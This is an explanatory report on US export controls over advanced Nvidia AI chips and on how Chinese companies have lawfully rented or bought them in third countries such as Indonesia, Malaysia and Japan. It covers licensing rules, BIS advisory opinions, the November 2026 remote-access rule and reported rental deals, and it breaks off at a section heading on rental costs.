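# How Chinese companies can lawfully use or buy advanced Nvidia chips outside China

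## Which chips are controlled, and how US export licensing works

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China, but Chinese companies have continued to use them in other countries, often lawfully. For example, a company in Shanghai can't buy a server built on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips, without a US licence, which US officials refuse by default. Yet for years the same company could rent an identical server in Jakarta and train its models there over the internet, because the rules covered where the hardware went and who received it, and the rented server stayed in Indonesia with its owner.

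The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, narrowed that gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule's changes are hard to follow without understanding the older system it builds on, which controls physical goods crossing borders.

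### The control entries and the measure of chip power

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The regulations contain a long list of numbered control entries, and exporters must first find the one that fits their product. The two most important entries for AI hardware are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers, boards and servers that contain them. The second matters because large buyers order servers or whole racks, rarely loose chips. A few related entries, whose numbers end in ".z", cover products that perform at the same level but are classified mainly for another feature, such as encryption. In this report, "advanced chips" means products covered by any of these entries. The November 2026 rule builds on the same entries, except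 for one paragraph of 3A090 that deals with memory chips, according to the list in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

A chip falls under 3A090 according to its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both already, so for most purposes TPP is just the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits.

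For example, Nvidia's H200, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the regulations exclude it.

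Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, and the B200, a Blackwell chip from Nvidia, has a TPP of roughly 36,000. A data centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall under 3A090.a if its TPP per square millimetre of silicon is 5.92 or higher. Without this second test, a designer could split a large chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, and sell them as a set.

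### When a sale needs a licence

The regulations distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to Thailand is a reexport. If its owner in Bangkok then sells it to another company in the city, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Each can require a licence, so BIS still has authority over the server after it reaches its first foreign buyer.

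US export controls also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips, and many go straight from Asian factories to Asian customers. These chips are covered by the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it meets the relevant technical description and is either the direct product of certain American technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC's production lines depend on American tools, so in practice the rule covers every advanced chip that Nvidia sells. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the rule's worldwide scope, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

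Whether a chip subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and these rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in the group, but BIS names it alongside the group in these rules. BIS also treats a buyer as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is.

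Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore were not in the restricted groups until the November 2026 rule added them by name. Before that, a data-centre company in Jakarta with no Chinese parent could generally import Blackwell servers without applying for a US licence. This partly explains the Shanghai company's position. The other reason is that, on the usual reading, renting out the servers did not count as any of the three kinds of movement.

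A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, on conditions BIS sets. Officials decide applications under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. A licence exception is a standing permission that an exporter can use without applying, if the transaction meets its terms. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, dates from January 2025 and is still in force. It covers certain shipments for developing and producing advanced chips.

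Some requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, such as how the buyer will use the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, not just certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A distributor who suspects that a customer is buying for someone else, and deliberately doesn't ask, may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense. The data centre requirement that BIS created in November 2026 also depends on the seller's knowledge, which is why so much of the argument about overseas chips concerns how thoroughly a seller must check.

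### The rules since 2022

BIS has revised the controls repeatedly, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS first requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China. |
| November 2023 | A revised rule takes effect, with TPP as the main measure, more countries and a test of where the buyer has its headquarters. |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, with a control on the weights of some AI models. |
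| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for sale to China. |
| May 2026 | BIS guidance states that sales of advanced chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence. |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

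The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the original rule of 7 October 2022 and supplied most of the vocabulary still in use. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but it remained in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. Morrison Foerster point out that, for the eighteen months in between, it was unclear whether the parts that only restated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

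### Licensed sale to China itself

A Chinese company can also seek to import the chips into China under a US export licence. Until 2026, approval was very unlikely for any chip in the H200's class. After meeting President Xi in South Korea in October 2025, President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into law on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

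To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, as does AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips exceed both. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the limits, as it did with earlier thresholds.

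The conditions on volume protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The total TPP shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For example, if American customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau may receive up to half a million. The cap rises only as US sales do, so it is tighter for a chip that American customers are replacing with newer ones.

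Before any shipment, an independent laboratory must test a sample from the batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the deal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States, and reexports to China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States first to qualify.

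The government collects its share through a 25% tariff when the chip enters the United States. The tariff applies only to products within two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth. One band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and covers the H200, and the other runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP and covers the MI325X. Nearly every use inside the United States is exempt, so in practice the tariff falls on chips bound for China. Importers cannot claim it back through the usual refund for re-exported goods.

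The licence requirements for chips in China cover who will use them as well as who buys them. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own users. If it plans to rent out computing power, BIS must receive a list of the intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or who have a parent company there. Military and military-intelligence users may not have access, either in person or over a network. A buyer that runs a cloud service may not share the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) with anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. These requirements were in place ten months before BIS regulated rentals abroad.

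BIS kept the presumption of denial for buyers outside China whose parent company is Chinese, so case-by-case review doesn't help a Chinese company that wants H200s for a site in Malaysia, for example. The law firm Pillsbury notes that corporate structure alone can be enough to rule out case-by-case review. As a result, the same company may have a better chance of getting a licence for a site in Shenzhen than for one in Johor, Malaysia.

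BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first real deliveries in August and put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

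On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are one likely cause. Reuters had reported earlier in the month that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval to enter the mainland. Most of those chips were probably not part of the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive later in November. No renewed shipments had been reported by early December.

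A Chinese company that relies on licensed sale gets a chip with less than half the TPP of a B200, in limited numbers, if both governments agree. It can weigh that against three ways of using chips abroad. It can rent computing power from a data centre or cloud company that owns the chips and keeps them outside China. It can have a subsidiary in another country buy them, though BIS now says this requires a licence. Or it can deal with the distributors, server makers and other intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user.

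## Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

When the company in Shanghai rents a server in Jakarta, it sends data and instructions over the internet and gets results back. It receives no hardware, controlled software or controlled "technology" (roughly, the know-how to develop, make or use something). In 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing power this way is a service the regulations don't cover, because the customer receives no item. Cloud companies relied on that view until November 2026.

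The view covers only the service itself. A rental usually involves other acts too, and the rules treat them differently.

| Act | Example | Position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping the server | A server maker sends Blackwell servers to Jakarta | An export or reexport. The need for a licence depended on the destination, the recipient and the known use. |
| Giving the customer controlled software or technology | The data centre sends a controlled program to Shanghai | An export or reexport of that program, which could need a licence. |
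| Providing the computing service | The customer trains a model on the servers remotely | Outside the EAR, so no licence. |
| Supporting a prohibited military or weapons use | An American engineer knowingly helps a customer design missiles | The engineer needed a licence even if no item moved. |

The Shanghai company's rental was therefore lawful if the servers had reached Jakarta lawfully, the operator sent the company nothing that was export-controlled, and nobody involved knew of a prohibited use.

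### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the regulations apply to a particular set of facts. It carries less weight than a regulation, but cloud companies had little other guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing, and that no other major US export agency had issued formal guidance on it.

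In October 2008, someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about companies that let customers store data or run programs on remote computers. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

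BIS also considered who exports a rented computer's output. It decided that the provider does not, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending it abroad. But a foreign customer can't be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. On this reading, the output of a rented American computer could normally leave the country without an exporter.

Renting out a chip fell outside the export rules only if no controlled software or technology reached the customer. A provider could send customers a program for connecting to the service if the program was publicly available, as open-source software is. Sending a controlled program would be an export, and providing non-public manuals or consulting could also fall under the EAR. Providers could transmit software by accident. The National Law Review pointed out that some cloud platforms load software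 into the memory of the user's computer to make the service faster, which counts as transmitting it. Avoiding such transfers is fairly easy for AI training, because customers can bring their own code and use open-source tools.

On 11 January 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the second opinion, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT administrators who maintained its systems, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data.

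The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) confirmed that the 2009 reasoning also applied to customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, though the bureau said technology might be. This applied even to foreign governments using encryption software that they would have needed a licence to download. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing on the opinion, thought it filled the remaining gap in the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve customers abroad.

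### Limits that already applied

A cloud provider could still break the law by knowingly helping a weapons programme. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the activities of "US persons", including American citizens and companies wherever they are. It applies to services, and it can apply even when the items involved are outside the EAR. In the 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the section applied to cloud computing. At that time, the section covered work on missiles for certain countries and on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS later added military intelligence.

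The restriction was narrow in practice because it depended on what the provider knew. The 2009 inquiry described providers who could not see what their customers were running, and BIS did not require them to find out. Section 744.6 did not apply to a data-centre company in Jakarta that was not American and employed no Americans.

Other rules applied to the hardware. A seller who knew that a server was meant for a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use needed a licence, even if exports to the destination country normally needed none. The Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties it considers security risks, also restricts the supply of items. A supplier generally needs a licence to send a listed company anything its list entry covers, but on the usual reading the company could still rent a server that someone else owned. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan,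 2026) presumed that any future cloud control would automatically cover listed companies. Being listed was a greater danger to data-centre operators than to companies renting servers, since a listed operator could lose its supply of American chips.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have affected rental

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. This would have restricted rental indirectly, because operators in Malaysia or Indonesia would have had fewer chips to rent out.

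A data-centre company could avoid some of this by becoming a "validated end user", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets in advance and then allows to import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this route to data centres a few months earlier in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The Diffusion Rule split it into a universal and a national version, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Because approval comes with conditions, BIS would have gained some say over whom these data centres served.

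The rule's control on model weights came closer to regulating rental. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, and Akin Gump notes that BIS added a foreign direct product rule so that weights produced abroad could be covered too. If the Shanghai company had trained a large enough model in Jakarta, the weights would have been a controlled item, and copying them home could have required a licence even though renting the servers was still a service.

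This control would have missed many models because it covered only those trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted those with published weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the bureau not to enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). This did not affect the three advisory opinions, the older weapons rules, or the 2023 licence requirement for chips going to companies with a Chinese parent. BIS later confirmed that the licence requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). None of these remaining rules and opinions stopped an Indonesian company from buying servers and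 renting them to a Chinese one.

### The policy statement of 13 May 2025

On the day it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a warning about chips used to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was presented as an update to earlier advisory opinions. It named three activities that might need a licence:

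- shipping advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another restricted country;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, with the same knowledge;
- providing support or services as a US person, while knowing that they may assist such training.

All three also required the person to know that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer did not meet that condition. The statement covered training but did not mention running a finished model.

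A change of use can count as an in-country transfer, even if the server never leaves its rack. BIS could therefore regulate some rentals without calling them exports, and the November 2026 rule takes the same approach.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". *Rescind and Replace* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, pointed out that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. An operator that depends on Nvidia chips has reason to take the threat seriously, even if the advisory opinions allow what it does.

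The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a companion document for sellers, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with eleven warning signs and seven recommended checks. One warning sign is a cloud provider that does not or cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Another is a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it has ordered. BIS advised extra scrutiny of sites able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. Ten megawatts can run roughly 5,000 to 7,000 recent Nvidia chips.

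The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance went further than the licence requirement. It suggested that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they are not giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. The suggested wording has no exception for civilian models, so a provider whose Chinese customer was lawfully training one could not truthfully sign it. A seller could still make the sale without the attestation, but would find it harder to claim it hadn't known if the customer turned out to be working for the military. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the documents were not regulations but set new standards for what the bureau would treat as knowledge and expect as due diligence.

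It does not seem to have ended the trade. A year later, Tan reported that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia and called the arrangements "perfectly legal".

### Does the reasoning hold up?

The obvious objection is that the chip controls exist to withhold computing power, which renting a chip still provides. According to Tan, the core argument for controlling cloud access is that it makes little sense to block the sale of a chip and then let the same buyer use it remotely. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* raised a similar puzzle about the 2014 opinion, noting that someone who runs Photoshop on a remote server uses it as if it were on their own hard drive. The objection is stronger for AI training, where the customer wants the finished model and has little reason to care where the chips are.

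A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, and the customer can't put a rented chip into a weapon. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need physical chips. But these differences between renting and owning matter little for training a large model, so the critics seem to me largely right on policy.

The legal case for the old view is better. The statute behind the EAR authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and a service is not obviously any of these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

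The 2009 opinion may not cover every rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security was answering an inquiry about providers that spread work across whatever machines were free. A company that rents thousands of identified Blackwell chips for several years is in a different position, and the bureau had warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

### Why BIS seldom put conditions on remote access

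The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have restricted rental without calling it an export, by allowing chips to be shipped on condition that the buyer kept certain users off them. The 2009 opinion describes one such condition. Licence exception APP allowed some computers to be shipped abroad but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS held that this restriction still applied after a cloud provider received the computer, and that similar conditions in an individual licence would too. It made an exception for clouds that combined so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. An operator that sets aside a cluster for one customer would struggle to rely on that exception.

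BIS used this power in January 2026, when it required applicants to disclose and screen remote users of H200s going to China. It rarely did so for data centres elsewhere, partly because chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore generally needed no licence before November 2026. To attach conditions, BIS would first have had to create a licence requirement, as it eventually did.

That doesn't explain why BIS held back in countries where licences were already necessary. Tan suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat, and wanted to save the restriction because they could use it only once. Renting also kept foreign customers on American technology and gave Washington some view of what Chinese companies were doing. BIS would also have found a restriction difficult to enforce, since it was already struggling to police hardware. These are Tan's inferences about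 BIS's motives, though they fit its behaviour.

By mid-2026 the government was no longer consistent about remote access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the order treated remote use of a model as a controlled release, contrary to all three advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's legal authority.

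In November BIS took a more cautious approach to chips, regulating the supply and use of the hardware. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position without fully overturning it. But BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that Chinese companies had used remotely, and Morrison Foerster call those claims contestable. For ordinary commercial rentals, I think operators who relied on the opinions have the better argument, because BIS had left them in place and tied its 2025 warning to military and weapons uses.

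## Renting from data centres in third countries

INF Tech is a real counterpart to the Shanghai company with servers in Jakarta. The Shanghai start-up, which develops AI for finance and health care, rents about 2,300 Blackwell chips from an Indonesian telecoms company. This is the easiest rental to analyse because the Wall Street Journal traced the chips from Nvidia to INF in November 2025.

### One rental, step by step

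The chain began in California, where Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer. Inspur's stake didn't create a licence requirement for the sale, because a sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export.

Aivres lined up INF as a customer for the Indonesian company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison before Indosat bought the servers, according to *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Tom's Hardware's account of the Journal's investigation. Operators have good reason to want a tenant before they spend the money, but finding one first means the supplier may know from the start that a Chinese company will use the servers. Before November 2026, that knowledge triggered a licence requirement only if it included knowledge of a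 prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use.

The supplier also had to check where the servers were going, whether anyone in the deal was on the Entity List, and whether the operator or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023. The test covered the company receiving the chips, not its tenants. Nvidia told reporters that its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments.

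Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips each (2,304 chips in all) for about $100 million. Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, and the racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025. The shipment was an export or a reexport, depending on where it started, but Indonesia was not yet among the restricted countries.

Under its contract with Indosat, INF could use the chips but did not own them. BIS's advisory opinions are usually read as treating this as a service that needs no licence. However, INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, so he would have needed a licence to support a prohibited military or weapons use, wherever the chips were.

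INF then had to bring in its data and code, which it continued to own. A Chinese company's own training data is not normally subject to US export rules, so this step rarely raised a licensing question. Taking the trained model home, the last step, did not raise one either, because BIS never enforced its control on model weights. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, described the whole procedure to Asia Times as exporting the data, training the model and importing it back.

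INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations, and that the company supports any customer that meets them. Representatives of Fudan University, where Qi heads the AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations, though only INF signed. Neither INF nor Fudan was on the Entity List. INF's cluster is small compared with those of the largest developers. Tan judges it big enough to fine-tune a frontier model, but far too small to train a new one.

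### The other known deals

The sums in press reports are not all comparable, since some are hardware prices and others are rent. The evidence also varies a good deal.

| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | Sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell | About $100 million for hardware | Unnamed sources, with comments from INF, Indosat and Nvidia |
| Unnamed Chinese developer | Unnamed data centre, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Not public | Unnamed people involved, and a company registration |
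| Tencent, reportedly | Datasection, Japan and Sydney | 15,000 B200, in the original orders | $1.2 billion in rent over three years | Company filings, except for Tencent's name |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200, planned | At least $2.5 billion for hardware | Unnamed sources, with comments from Aolani and Nvidia |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia | Not public | Not public | Documents that Bloomberg reviewed |

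### Hard drives to Malaysia

Customers can usually send their data over the internet, but this may be slow for a large training run. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Sending that much data at 100 megabits per second would take about 74 days.

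Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, close to the size of INF's cluster. Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data had left the country. The team flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

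The company had used the same data centre in July 2024, signing through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, after Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of who was using their chips, the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead. On the usual reading of the rules, the change made no legal difference to the rental, but it could matter for the supply of new servers, where the seller's knowledge of the users is legally relevant.

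Huang and Lin did not name the Chinese company or the data centre. Their account relies mostly on people involved in the work, though they also saw the Malaysian company's registration. Nvidia did not address the case in its reply, but said that having the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure was good for US security. The Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry did not respond. A few days later the Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

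### Tencent and Datasection

The best evidence on prices and terms comes from Datasection, a publicly listed Tokyo company that must disclose large contracts. It moved from marketing data into AI computing in 2025.

In July, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced a three-year contract for 5,000 B200 chips in Osaka at $135.3 million a year. Datasection could extend the contract by two years. In October, its *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025) added 10,000 B200s in Sydney for the same customer, at $800 million over three years. Press reports of 15,000 chips and $1.2 billion combine the two contracts. They often describe the deal as Japanese, although two-thirds of the chips were meant for Australia.

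The filings describe the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. It deals with Datasection through a small Tokyo company, NowNaw Japan. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the deal. Barron's also named Tencent, citing one such person. Asked about this, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The chips, sums and terms are well documented, but Tencent's role is likely rather than confirmed.

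The $1.2 billion figure predates several changes to the deal. In December 2025 the Sydney order moved to the newer B300 chip, and the rent rose to $891 million over three years. The customer also agreed to pay $74 million for a cluster reserved for its own use, according to Datasection's *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). That brings the two contracts to about $1.37 billion, if the price of the Japanese one hasn't changed. The Japanese site moved from Osaka to Inzai, near Tokyo, because the customer wanted faster connections.

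The customer did not want to wait for either site. From September 2025 Datasection supplied it with computing power from servers owned by an unnamed overseas company, for an average of $33.2 million a month in early 2026. Datasection's August *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) announced that Datasection was withdrawing from this arrangement in return for a $35 million fee from NowNaw. The fee reflected the profit Datasection would have made over the remaining 18 months, which suggests that NowNaw expected to keep serving the customer without Datasection.

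The same filing reported delays to full operation at Datasection's own sites. Thirteen months after the first order, the customer still did not have full use of the 15,000 chips for which the deal is known, and had been using another company's chips instead. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reported in May that Datasection was operating 20,180 chips, but that its Japanese and Australian sites would start opening only in July. Most of the chips in use then therefore probably belonged to the overseas company.

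### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

The largest reported rental is by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 500 Blackwell racks in Malaysia. Reuters relayed the report and put the likely cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for research outside China and to serve customers around the world.

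Aolani would own and run the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and that the first payments for the new servers had already been made. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

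Aolani told the Journal that it had about $100 million of hardware, which the plan would increase roughly 25-fold. It is unclear who is paying for the servers, which matters legally because ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy them itself. Paying rent in advance doesn't make a tenant the owner, but a lease becomes harder to distinguish from a purchase as the tenant finances and controls more of the hardware.

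Aolani told Reuters that it was fully compliant. Nvidia had no objection, and told Tom's Hardware that the rules are designed to let companies build and run clouds in unrestricted countries. That description was correct under the rules in force in March.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were leasing data centres from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen models had been trained at least partly there. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which summarises the report, says that operators saw demand grow after April 2025, when Washington tightened its restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China.

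Bloomberg later reviewed documents describing how Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (August 2026). The contract runs through another Singaporean company that Alibaba ultimately owns. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed commented. US officials are investigating Megaspeed for possible diversion, meaning that chips may have gone to places where they needed a licence. That question concerns the hardware and is separate from Alibaba's rental.

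The evidence is thinner for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. After it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company in a post of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of accessing others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Such remote access was generally legal. A few days after the post, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely.

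### The negotiations over Rubin

By early 2026 Chinese developers were trying to rent Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips that follows Blackwell. Nvidia presented Rubin in January and named only American customers. Chinese companies then began negotiating for Rubin systems in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The summary names no Chinese company or operator and gives no price, so it is evidence of interest but not of a completed deal.

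Chinese developers rented from data centres abroad because they increasingly accepted that Chinese chips would not catch up soon, and each new Nvidia generation widened the gap for anyone who could not use it. They also had less to spend than their American rivals. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that China's largest cloud companies spent $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, about a tenth as much as their American counterparts.

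Tom's Hardware suggested that the legal position had changed the week its article appeared. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act that January, but the Senate did not, so the negotiations remained lawful until BIS acted in November. Whether a Chinese company can take a large lease of Rubin chips now depends on the new licence requirement.

### What renting costs

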